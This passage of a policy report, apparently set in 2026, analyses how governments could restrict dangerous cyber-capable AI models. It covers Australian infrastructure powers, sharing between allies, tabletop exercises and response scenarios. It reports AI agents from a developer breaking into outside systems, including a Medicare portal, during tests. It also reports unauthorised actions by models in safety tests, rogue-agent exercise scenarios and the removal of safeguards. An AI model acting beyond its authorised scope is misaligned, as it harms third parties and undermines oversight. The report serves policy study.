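- an order to hand over information;
- an order to do something, or stop doing it, such as disconnecting a system;
- intervention by the Australian Signals Directorate, whose staff can enter the network, analyse or change its software, and remove computers.

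Direct intervention is a last resort, allowed only if the operator is unwilling or unable to deal with the incident itself and the prime minister and the defence minister both agree. An authorisation lasts up to 20 days. The minister normally has to consult the operator first, but can skip this step and give permission orally if a delay would defeat the purpose. The government could therefore act within hours. The Directorate cannot use these powers to attack whoever caused the incident.

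CISA has no comparable power over private companies in the United States. How much intervention helps depends on how well the Directorate's staff know the system they are entering. Technology companies objected when parliament debated the powers in 2020 and 2021, partly because outsiders who change an unfamiliar network can make an incident worse. That risk is a good reason to keep intervention as a last resort, but it applies less to a simple order to disconnect a pump controller from the internet.

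Part 3A does not apply to foreign developers, because the Act covers assets in Australia. The minister could probably give orders to an Australian data centre running a dangerous model if the data centre was a critical asset and an incident affected it. A test result without an incident would not be enough. The powers were also of little use in the Medicare case, since the government could tell its own agency to fix the portal.

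The Telecommunications Act 1997 could reach a little further, because it lets agencies ask internet providers to help prevent crime. Agencies have used this power to block websites. In 2013, the corporate regulator accidentally blocked about 250,000 sites while trying to block a few scams. Users could easily avoid a block on a model's website with software that hides their location.

The same Act lets the police and the domestic intelligence agency require technical help from foreign companies with users in Australia, to investigate serious crimes or protect national security. This could help them understand an attack. The power was written with encrypted messages in mind, and using it to make a developer withdraw a model would stretch it considerably.

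Before the Medicare breach, the Australian government had been moving away from new AI laws. In 2024 it proposed mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI, but its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied on existing laws and a new AI Safety Institute, funded with about A$30 million. The plan for AI safety legislation in 2027 is a change of direction.

To deal with a case like the Medicare breach, the new law would need to require foreign developers to tell Australia promptly when their models break into Australian systems, and to keep the logs. Both duties would be easier to enforce than a ban, because a company such as OpenAI has Australian customers and would not want to lose them. A right for the Safety Institute to test models sold in Australia would also help, though the institute has a small budget and would probably have to rely heavily on AISI's and CAISI's work.

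### Comparison with the United States

The United States has wider reach because many of the developers are American. When the Commerce Department acted against Fable 5, the model went offline everywhere, while an EU, UK or Australian order would directly affect only local users. European law is better suited to slower cases, where there is time to collect evidence and the developer wants to stay on the market.

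| | Power to restrict a model | Speed | Technical capacity | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Export-control letter against foreign access; no clear power over purely domestic use | Hours, as in June 2026 | Strong: CAISI and the NSA, but access before release is voluntary | Very limited for export controls |
| European Union | Express power to have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled on the EU market | Possibly days for an interim order; months by the normal route | Strong rights of access, but a small AI Office; ENISA has had Mythos 5 since September | Full review by the EU courts |
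| United Kingdom | No specific power; temporary emergency regulations in an extreme case | A day for emergency regulations, which Parliament must approve within a week | Strong: AISI, but access is voluntary | Courts can strike down emergency regulations |
| Australia | No specific power over developers; can give orders to, or take over the defence of, critical infrastructure | Hours, once an incident is under way or imminent | Strong in cyber defence; the AI Safety Institute is new and small | The usual review statute does not cover Part 3A authorisations, but the High Court and Federal Court can still check that they are lawful |

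## Warnings and evidence shared between governments

A government with no power over a foreign model can still prepare if it learns early enough what the model can do. With an American model, the developer usually knows first, followed by CAISI or the NSA if the developer lets them test it. They could pass four things to other countries.

| What they could share | Usual channel | What blocks it |
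|---|---|---|
| A public warning | Statements by national cyber agencies | Very little, once the authors leave out classified material |
| Specific vulnerabilities | The software's maker, then national response teams and a public notice | Secrecy until a patch exists; spy agencies may want to keep a flaw for themselves |
| Test results | Contact between testing institutes; published reports | Company confidentiality; classification of the NSA's results |
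| Access to the model | An agreement between the developer and each foreign body | Export rules, requests from the US government, fear of theft |

A warning may persuade a hospital board to spend more on security, but it won't identify which of its systems are weak. Test results help officials judge how urgent the problem is. Access to the model is the most useful, because a country can then run it on its own government's software, which nobody abroad is likely to check.

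Patches and vulnerability reports cross borders fairly easily. A browser maker sends the same patch to users everywhere, and US export rules exempt vulnerability reports from the controls on intrusion software. Advice on which flaws to fix first may be harder to share. The law firm Pillsbury describes the partners of the US clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, as AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, so a foreign agency would probably have to get the clearinghouse's priorities through CISA.

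### The Five Eyes warning

The Five Eyes are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which have shared intelligence closely since the years after the Second World War. On 22 June 2026 their cyber agencies published a joint warning, NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). Six officials signed it:

- Stephanie Crowe, Australian Cyber Security Centre
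- Rajiv Gupta, Canadian Centre for Cyber Security
- Catriona Robinson, New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre
- Richard Horne, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre
- David Imbordino, NSA
- Nick Andersen, CISA

The Five Eyes agencies expected frontier models to exceed what industry was preparing for and to transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. They did not name a model or describe a particular kind of attack. CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* reads the warning as a forecast that advanced hacking skills would become broadly available within the year, despite developers' efforts to restrict them. If so, the agencies were roughly right, because by September anyone could download GLM-5.3.

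The agencies advised business leaders to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install patches faster, replace software its maker no longer supports, tighten control over who can log in, and rehearse their response to a break-in. They admitted that none of this was new. They also told organisations to use AI to defend themselves.

The statement did not commit the five governments to anything, including telling one another when a model crosses a threshold, exchanging test results or helping allies get access. CyberScoop points out that the agencies also cited no classified evidence. That made the warning easy to publish, but readers outside government had no way to check the timeline.

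### An export order with no exception for allies

The agencies published their advice ten days after the Commerce Department issued its order against Anthropic, when both models were still offline. Two of the six signatories worked for the US government, which had issued the order. The other four, from Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, were urging organisations to defend themselves with AI while their closest ally kept two of the best models from them.

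Commerce could have made an exception. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had given favourable treatment to 18 allies and partners, including the other four Five Eyes countries. Exempting whole countries risked diversion through front companies, but that risk doesn't apply to a body like AISI or the Canadian cyber centre, whose identity Anthropic could easily confirm.

The order caused alarm among foreign governments about relying on American AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes decisions about access quietly moving out of open politics and into national security. In India, Reddy's *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* links the new US oversight to uncertainty about who will get frontier models at all.

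Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey propose some practical remedies. They want the UK to run frontier AI on local computers as protection against a "foreign kill switch", list loss of access in national risk registers, and negotiate guarantees of access with other governments. Running a model locally usually means using open weights, and the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the best closed ones. A guarantee would keep the better models available, but the US government would be most tempted to break it in an emergency, when an ally would need it.

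Australia has even fewer options. *Sovereignty through managed dependence* (Merchant, 2026) argues that the country has not faced up to its dependence on the United States, which arises because only American and Chinese companies develop frontier AI.

### Allied access since June

Security ministers from the five countries met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August. In their communiqué, *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (Australian Department of Home Affairs, 2026), they committed to deeper work with industry, including "enabling timely access to frontier models". They did not say who should get access or how soon. They also discussed which characteristics of a model might call for extra government scrutiny, but the communiqué does not list any. That discussion could be the start of a shared threshold.

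Six days later, on 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model that AISI had missed. British officials told the Financial Times they feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

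On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior US official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model". Kelly (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the two companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days before the report.

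If that was the policy, officials had applied it loosely. AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards alongside US officials before the June release. It had also tested Astra, although the US government may have finished its own review first.

American officials have a reasonable argument for going first, since their own networks are a major target and every extra organisation with access adds to the risk of a leak. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* warns of stolen intellectual property and tampering when outsiders handle a sensitive model. But British systems run much of the same software as American ones, and making AISI wait wastes the expertise it has gained from years of testing unreleased models. The US review can take up to 30 days and ends when trusted partners get the model, so a British test that starts afterwards may come too late to influence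 the release.

The National Cyber Director cannot order a developer to withhold a model from an ally. Anthropic still appears to have complied, and it had good reason to after June. The company said it was working with the government to include international partners "as quickly as possible".

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position after lobbying by the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and that AISI would again get unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) repeats the report and calls the September request an order, though Politico and Bloomberg's British source did not.

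The UK therefore has access on better terms than most allies. ENISA got Mythos 5 but not Mythos 5.1, and less is public about what Canada, Australia and New Zealand receive. But no published agreement protects the UK's access. Dacombe (2026), in *Britain can’t ban its way to AI power*, had already called the arrangement patronage that depended on the goodwill of American companies and, officials suspected, the US government. A minister's lobbying restored access within about three weeks of the Politico report, and a new dispute could end it as quickly.

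### Whether the US framework allows sharing

The August framework for testing covered models might settle who can share what, but the White House has not published it. The News International's *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (2026) relays a July Financial Times report that one purpose was to clarify who could have access to advanced models. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) still listed sharing with foreign governments as an unanswered question. Conner's employer, the Center for American Progress, says the secrecy does not reassure US allies.

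The executive order behind the framework does not settle whether an allied testing institute could count as a "trusted partner". The US government helps to choose the partners and could leave foreign bodies out. The September request is the best evidence of how officials read the arrangement. Officials seem to have wanted allies to wait for the US review, without barring them permanently.

The law firm Wilson Sonsini warns that developers may learn little about how the government evaluated their models, so they could not pass the details to anyone else. The NSA could send its findings directly to its four Five Eyes counterparts, which handle American secrets every day, so classification is a small obstacle there. It is a large obstacle for France, Japan and the EU's AI Office, which are outside that arrangement and would need separate agreements.

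### What joint testing provides

CAISI and AISI have worked together longest on safeguards. *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* (Whittaker, of the law firm Burges Salmon) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI let both institutes evaluate and help strengthen their protections in 2025. AISI said the developers gave deep access to their systems. Such work helps third countries even if they never see the results, because the improved safeguards apply to users everywhere.

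The two institutes' July assessment of Kimi K3 helped other governments more directly because it came out before the planned release of the weights. The institutes did not need an American developer's permission, as K3 is Chinese and was already available to the public. Joint reports on unreleased American models are much harder to produce because the developer has to agree, AISI has to get the model in time, and CAISI has to be free to publish.

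Other countries therefore depend heavily on what AISI publishes by itself. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests since November 2023 and is partly meant to give governments a shared understanding of the technology. AISI also disclosed the 19 unauthorised actions that models took during its July tests. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that these came from 122 test runs and that AISI found no resulting real-world harm. Any government could use those figures to decide how tightly to control its own tests.

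The wider network of institutes works more slowly, with members running the same tests on the same models and comparing their methods. A 2025 exercise on AI agents included cybersecurity tasks. Ten members, including the United States, the UK, the EU, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, launched the network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in late 2025.

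This makes one country's results easier for another to interpret, since scores depend partly on how the tester runs the model. But the network has no power to obtain a model, and its members have no known duty to alert one another when a test finds a dangerous capability. A member without its own agreement with a developer usually has to wait for the public release.

Butcher reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham pledged at the United Nations to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue common safety standards. But President Trump thinks American developers should largely regulate themselves, so binding rules on sharing test results seem unlikely for now.

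### Contact with China

The United States also has reasons to talk to China, the other country that develops frontier models. After a summit in September 2026, it announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. There is no public record of either government using the channel.

Neither the American nor the Chinese government is known to have promised to warn the other about a dangerous cyber capability. Such a warning would be awkward, because an American official who described an unreleased model's abilities would be telling China which attacks to expect and which skills to copy. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and CISA publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

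A narrower and more realistic use of an incident channel is to explain accidents. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese ministry during a test, as OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal, Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government. A quick message that it was an accident could prevent retaliation. But a government that had ordered the attack would send the same message, so the American side would need to back it up with the agent's logs.

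The other government would also have to be willing to take the message. In February 2023, after the US shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The US government can also only report an accident it knows about. OpenAI took weeks to notice the Medicare breach, and a line between the two governments would not have shortened that delay.

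## What tabletop exercises have shown

In a tabletop exercise, officials and sometimes companies talk through a simulated crisis while the organisers feed them new information. The US government began rehearsing AI-related cyber incidents this way in 2024, almost two years before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Several problems came up in exercises after that before governments faced them in 2026. But nearly all the published scenarios start with an attack, so they show little about what a government would do if it had only a worrying test result.

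### CISA's exercises and playbook

On 13 June 2024, CISA ran the federal government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. According to CISA, more than 50 specialists spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, working through a simulated incident involving an AI-enabled system. CyberScoop (2024) lists the FBI, the NSA, the Pentagon, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, OpenAI, Microsoft, IBM and Palantir among the participants. The cyber agencies of the other four Five Eyes countries observed.

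CISA did not say what the simulated incident was, which Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) describes as standard practice for such exercises. It also did not publish what the participants decided, so the most useful evidence is who took part. A leading developer, the FBI and allied agencies were in contact from the first hour, which did not happen in any of the main cases of 2026.

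Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI models, hosted a second exercise that September. In January 2025 CISA published a playbook for sharing information about AI security incidents, which it says the two exercises helped refine. The playbook sets out what a company should tell CISA about an attack on an AI system or a flaw in one, and what CISA will do with the report. It is voluntary and gives CISA no power over a model.

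The playbook mostly treats the AI system as the target of an attack, but in 2026 OpenAI's models were the attackers. It also relies on companies contacting CISA. Amazon instead took its warning about Fable 5 to the White House and the Treasury.

### RAND's cyberattack with no known culprit

RAND, an American research organisation, runs exercises on crises caused by advanced AI. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, and the *"Day After" AGI Games* page now gives a total in the hundreds. Each run takes two hours and has two turns. The players act as the president's most senior national-security advisers and recommend a response.

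*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. A cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems, and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who did it until the second turn, set one week later, when the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

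In the first turn, the players could not settle on a response without knowing who the attacker was. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves near Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI agent, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. The United States could hardly confront China and seek its help at the same time. Some steps made sense in either case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

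All four groups wanted to shut down the riskiest systems, but they did not know which systems those were or whether the government could organise a shutdown. They relied instead on Homeland Security's general list of critical-infrastructure sectors. Many players pointed out that private companies employ most of the people who understand advanced AI, so the government might need a developer's help to analyse the attacking agents. RAND recruited players from government, its own staff, universities and think tanks, so it seems that no developer took part.

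Smith and colleagues concluded that the government needed faster analysis of AI-enabled attacks, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed plan written in advance. The players also wanted a back channel to China for discussing rogue AI agents. The US government announced a channel for AI incidents after the September 2026 summit, about 11 months after RAND published the report.

### A government-backed model in Europe

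RAND Europe, AISI and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, used the same two-turn format with officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 1 July 2026) describes the exercises, in which 15 to 20 senior officials from each country played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals are using a model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The players' government has publicly backed and funded the model's developer, so acting against the model means admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset.

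Much of the discussion was about whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis. The players had no independent way to test FlowGPT and had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them. They also had no baseline assessment of which hospitals, utilities or government systems were most exposed, so they could not decide which to protect first. Their ideas ranged from restricting model access to staging simulated attacks on critical systems.

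In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. Any deal the players had struck with FlowGPT's developer then loses most of its value. Within about two months of the report, Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 put real governments in a similar position, although that model was some months behind the best hosted ones.

The officials wanted escalation thresholds agreed in advance, their own technical staff to evaluate models, and international arrangements that could start quickly. They also found that specific, practical information for the organisations most at risk was more useful than a broad public warning, of the kind the Five Eyes issued in June 2026.

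### Other exercises in 2025 and 2026

In spring 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) spent a full day on possible paths for AI development. The day was closer to forecasting than to a crisis rehearsal. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* urges governments to start assessing the most difficult scenarios immediately, but calls its findings preliminary.

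On 18 May 2026, six weeks after the Mythos announcement, finance ministries, central banks and supervisors from the G7 countries worked through a large simulated cyberattack on all seven countries at once, according to the U.S. Treasury (2026). In its announcement, the Treasury called the exercise a success but did not say whether AI played any part in the scenario, how long anything took or what went wrong.

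Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, announced on 16 October that the G7 now plans exercises specifically on AI (Colliander, *AI-attacker mot banker ökar*, 2026). The official communiqué, as quoted in Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *G7*, was vaguer, stating that ministers had discussed frontier models' effect on cyber risk and how to improve "collective preparedness". EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) reported the next day that no date had been set.

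Two American exercises simulated cyberattacks during a crisis over Taiwan. In July, members of the House of Representatives weighed responses to simulated Chinese attacks, some of them AI-enabled, on US infrastructure (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*). The organisers of the second exercise warned in October that Washington should prepare for attacks that disrupt civilian services and put pressure on Taiwan without starting a war (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Recent Taiwan simulation highlights US cyberdefense gaps against China, experts warn*). In both exercises the players knew that China was the opponent, so they did not have to work out who was attacking, the question that had divided RAND's players.

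AI companies run private exercises too. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are planning for the public reaction to a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet or power. OpenAI confirmed that it holds preparedness exercises, while Anthropic declined to comment. The planning Curi describes focuses on educating members of Congress, so it may do little to prepare the companies for the first call from an agency.

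### The exercises beside the events of 2026

| | CISA, June 2024 | RAND, 2025 | RAND Europe, AISI and Mila, 2026 | Events of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who called the first meeting | CISA | The national security adviser, played by the facilitator | The organisers, who began with a cabinet meeting | The Treasury secretary and the Federal Reserve chair, over Mythos |
| Did players know which law to use? | Not published | They doubted that a broad shutdown was feasible; the report names no statute | Not among the main findings | Commerce chose export controls, on disputed grounds |
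| Time to identify the source | Not published | One week, fixed by the script | None; the model was known from the start | About a week after Hugging Face's disclosure; eight weeks for the Medicare breach |
| Was the developer in the room? | Yes, OpenAI and others | No | A fictional developer supplied information | By phone before the Fable 5 order; in person two days after it |
| When did allies hear? | Four allied agencies observed | Players wanted faster channels | Players debated whom to tell | No known warning before the Fable 5 order; 12 weeks for the Medicare breach |

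Every exercise began with the right people already assembled. In June 2026, assembling them was the hard part, and it depended partly on chance, because Amazon's warning came up during a call about something else. The April meeting with the banks also had no set procedure. *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, published in the Yale Journal on Regulation, has since proposed one.

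The exercises correctly predicted that governments would depend on developers for information, as they did after the Hugging Face and Medicare intrusions. Players in RAND's exercise also worried about attribution, and the exercise's one-week delay was close to the time OpenAI took to say publicly that its models had attacked Hugging Face.

The missing threshold was also predictable, because Wasil and colleagues had called for preset triggers and regular drills in 2024. One scenario they analysed on paper involved users getting past the safeguards of a publicly released model. That scenario concerned biological weapons, but officials faced much the same problem with Fable 5.

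The published exercises missed at least four things:

- **A danger with no attack.** Mythos Preview and Fable 5 alarmed officials because of what the models could do. A player who starts with 26 deaths does not have to decide whether a test score justifies an order.
- **An attack nobody notices.** RAND's players knew at once that something terrible had happened. Nobody noticed the Medicare breach for about eight weeks.
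- **An ally that takes the model away.** The European players worried about sharing intelligence with allies and about restraining their own national developer. They apparently did not have to plan for Washington cutting off a foreign model that their hospitals used.
- **A developer that disagrees.** Anthropic disputed the evidence, and officials distrusted the company. Scripted information from a fictional developer cannot easily reproduce an argument between people who have already fallen out.

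The legal question also got little attention. The report on RAND's four runs does not mention export controls, the power used to take Fable 5 offline. This may be partly because players advising the president tend to discuss what to do and leave the legal basis to their staff.

### How much weight the findings can bear

The groups are small and the organisers choose them. RAND's four runs had 50 participants in all. Only 17 were current or former US officials, and 11 of those were in the fourth run. RAND deliberately invited people who worked on AI policy or had shown an interest in it, so its players were probably quicker to take a rogue AI agent seriously than a typical cabinet.

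Organisers also choose the crisis. Smith and colleagues say they favoured a loss-of-control scenario because of how much damage it might do, and they changed it slightly between runs. Participants who are told about rogue agents will ask for ways to fight them, so their requests are not evidence of how likely such agents are. One of the main conclusions of the European exercises was that governments need independent technical capacity to evaluate AI. AISI does this kind of work and helped design the exercises, so they are not independent evidence for that conclusion, though it seems right given what happened in 2026.

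In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) argues that American cyber policy has spent 30 years treating imagined catastrophes as inevitable, and that the news media then treat the existence of a scenario as evidence of the threat. This is a good reason not to treat an exercise as a forecast, but a weaker objection to using one to test procedures, because a fire drill can show that an exit is locked whether or not a fire is likely.

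Players face no real consequences for a bad decision. RAND's players went as far as discussing electromagnetic pulse weapons, which can destroy electronics over a wide area, as a way to fight the rogue agents. Real officials would probably be more cautious in some respects, because their decisions could lead to lawsuits from companies or disrupt hospital services. But the Fable 5 order suggests that they can also act on thin evidence when they are worried.

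Selective publication may be the worst problem. CISA and the G7 have an understandable reason to hide weaknesses from attackers, but agencies also have a reason to hide embarrassing results. RAND has published far more than either, but its report on four runs covers only a small part of its series. Outsiders cannot tell whether the unpublished runs went better or worse.

Exercises are better at finding gaps than at showing that a plan works. If experienced officials with two uninterrupted hours and a helpful facilitator cannot say how to shut down a dangerous system, they would probably do worse in a real emergency in the middle of the night. The evidence for a gap is stronger when separate groups run into it, as all four RAND groups did with shutdowns and all three European groups did with evaluating the model. RAND also proposes repeating its scenario with players who can identify the attacker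 quickly. Changing that one condition would give some evidence about whether quick identification helps.

More realistic exercises would also help. *Train as you fight* (West and Gologorsky, 2026) argues that government agencies need military-style exercises because checklists and written plans do not expose operational blind spots. Almost any exercise can be called a success without shared criteria for judging the results, and FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* (2026) argues that agencies and infrastructure operators should use such criteria.

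### A specification for testing who acts first

An exercise on this question should run for two full days and start without a meeting. The players should be the people who would answer the phone in a real incident at BIS, CAISI, the NSA, CISA, the FBI and the Treasury, along with their lawyers. A real developer, one of its large customers and two allied cyber agencies should also take part. Everyone should stay in their own office and know only what reaches them.

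At the start of the scenario, an American company offers a hosted model to the public, and hospitals in several allied countries use it. The model writes exploits better than any open-weight model. The NSA has not designated it a covered frontier model, and nobody has reported any harm.

The organisers prepare two versions of the timed information and pick one at random for each run. In the mild version, older public models can do everything the bypass allows. In the serious version, the bypass lets the model write exploits that no other available model can write.

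| Hour | Who receives it | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The customer and the developer | The customer's researchers have found a safeguard bypass |
| 2 | Whichever official the customer decides to call | A spoken description, with no documents |
| 6 | The developer, and CAISI if anyone has involved it | Enough detail to try the bypass on this model and on older ones |
| 20 | One allied cyber agency | Somebody has broken into a hospital network, and the cause is unknown |
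| 30 | The developer | Logs that show whether its model was involved |
| 44 | Everyone | A foreign laboratory will release the weights of a similar model in 11 days |

In the exercise, an agency that wants to restrict the model has to write the order, cite the legal provision and get the signature of the official who would sign it in a real case. It can instead call the developer and ask, but the developer may refuse. Each agency also decides what evidence to show the developer, what to tell allies and when any restriction should end. Independent lawyers rule on each order within two hours. To give the decisions consequences, the developer's finance staff estimate its losses for every hour the model is offline, and the officials defend their choices at a mock congressional hearing the following week.

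**Measures of success.** The organisers set targets before the first run, for example:

- an official with the power to restrict the model has the facts by hour 6;
- the independent lawyers uphold the order;
- the developer receives written evidence within 24 hours of any order;
- the allied agency hears about the bypass before hour 20, when it has to deal with the break-in;
- any restriction in the mild version ends before hour 44, while one in the serious version stays until the developer has fixed the bypass.

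Six runs with different duty officers, three of each version, would show whether the results depend on who is on duty. The organisers should commit in advance to publishing the timeline of every run, including the failures, and remove only the technical details that would help an attacker.

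## Who acts first in four scenarios

The laws and events of 2026 are enough to work out who would probably act first in four scenarios. In each, the model writes exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview did in April, and nobody has yet used the model in an attack.

- A US company offers the model to the public as a hosted service, and somebody finds a way past its safeguards.
- A US company uses the model only inside the company and has not planned a release.
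- A Chinese company publishes the model's weights, having announced the date about two weeks ahead.
- Somebody steals the weights from a US laboratory.

In the table, "compulsory" means the law requires someone to obey. "Voluntary" means the step binds nobody or needs someone's consent, and "untested" means nobody has used the power in this way. Times start when the person or body taking the step learns of the danger.

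| | Hosted US model, safeguards bypassed | US model used only internally | Open weights from China | Weights stolen from a US laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to know first | Whoever finds the bypass, then the developer | The developer's testers | The Chinese developer | The thief, then the developer or a spy agency |
| Within an hour | Developer blocks the technique or switches the model off (voluntary) | Developer pauses the model (voluntary) | Developer holds back the weights, or download sites remove them (voluntary) | Developer cuts off access (voluntary); FBI tells internet companies to preserve records (compulsory) |
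| Within a day | Commerce requires a licence for foreign access (compulsory, but no court has ruled on it) | Developer tells CAISI or the NSA (voluntary); Commerce restricts foreign staff (untested) | Cyber agencies publish warnings (voluntary); Beijing stops the release (untested) | FBI gets a search warrant (compulsory); CISA helps if invited (voluntary) |
| Within a week | CAISI tests a repair (voluntary); European Commission restricts the model (untested) | NSA designates the model, if the developer cooperates (voluntary) | CAISI and AISI test the model (voluntary); CISA orders federal agencies to fix exposed flaws (compulsory) | FBI seizes copies on US servers (compulsory, if it can find them) |
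| Within a month | FTC seeks an injunction (untested) | Commerce demands information under the Defense Production Act (compulsory, but no court has ruled on it) | Agencies bar the model from their contracts (compulsory for contractors) | Treasury freezes the thief's US assets (compulsory) |
| What nobody can do | Clearly order the developer to stop serving Americans | Find a model the developer keeps quiet about, or clearly order the company to stop using it | Recall the copies | Recall the copies or prove that the thief deleted them |

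### A hosted model with a safeguard bypass

The developer acts first, because only it can block a prompt or switch off the service within the hour, and it needs no legal power to do so. The government's fastest way to compel a developer is an export-control letter like the one Anthropic received in June, about a day after Amazon's chief executive raised the alarm.

How soon officials learn of a bypass depends on whom its finder tells. Anthropic has promised to report significant bypasses, and the Super Intelligence Force expects the same of other developers, but an outside researcher has no duty to tell the government.

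Most of the later work needs the developer's cooperation. CAISI could check a fix under its existing testing agreements. The European Commission and the FTC may both have the power to act, but they would have to show that the developer probably broke the law. A cooperative developer would probably have fixed the bypass before either finished.

### A model used only inside its developer

Governments depend most on the developer in this case. The research model that did most of the hacking at Hugging Face had no announced release, and OpenAI had missed warnings from its own systems for weeks.

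Executive Order 14409 does not exclude such models. Under the White House text, a developer can ask whether a model "under development" counts as covered. But the government's 30 days of access start only if the developer plans to release the model to trusted partners.

California comes closest to compulsory oversight. Under SB 53, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Developers write the assessments themselves, and the office cannot order them to stop using a model. A model that became dangerous the day after one summary might not appear in another for three months. It might not appear at all if its developer thought the model could help with many small attacks but not a single catastrophe.

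Commerce could send a letter the same day to restrict foreign engineers who work directly with the weights, and it has fairly strong authority to do so under export control law. However, the company's American staff could keep using the model, as could any AI agents they had started. The letter would address spying by foreign employees but not the danger of another accidental break-in.

*The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) argues that safeguards should cover risky internal uses of AI models. I find this more convincing than leaving internal use alone, because in the Hugging Face and Medicare cases the people harmed were outside the company and had no say in its tests. The opposing argument is that the company can stop the model quickly, few people have access to it, and researchers need to study dangerous models before anyone can make them safe.

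A modest remedy would be a law requiring companies to tell one federal agency within a few days when an internal model crosses a published level of capability. The law would also have to require testing, or a company could avoid reporting by not testing its models.

### An open-weight model from China

The developer again acted first with GLM-5.3. Z.ai used its two-week delay to test the model with vetted security partners, then published the weights under the MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. That licence lets anyone use, change and share the weights.

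Foreign governments may need longer than two weeks to find out what a model can do. CAISI finished its assessment of the earlier GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai released the weights. It was faster with Kimi K3, which people could use as a hosted service before the weights came out.

Only China could directly order a Chinese laboratory to wait. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) describes reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models. Uren expects the Chinese government to become less comfortable with these releases as the models get better at hacking. Washington and London have no control over whether Beijing imposes such restrictions, which would protect other countries but also take useful models away from their defenders.

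### How far anyone can contain published weights

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party spent seven months investigating Chinese open-weight models. In their report of 20 November, the committees' chairmen warn that safeguards on GLM-5.3 can be removed with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. They also cite an American developer's finding that GLM-5.3 builds complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged five months earlier to be too dangerous for general release.

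The chairmen conclude that the US can no longer assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity. AISI had already estimated the gap at four to seven months in July, so this is less of a change than it sounds. The comparison with Mythos also comes from a company that competes with Z.ai. But a five-month lead is short when defenders take weeks to install a patch.

The report deals with the danger that American companies come to depend on Chinese models that might contain hidden weaknesses, and the danger that attackers use those models. These dangers need different remedies. Most available restrictions apply to law-abiding American users, so they help with dependence but do little about attacks.

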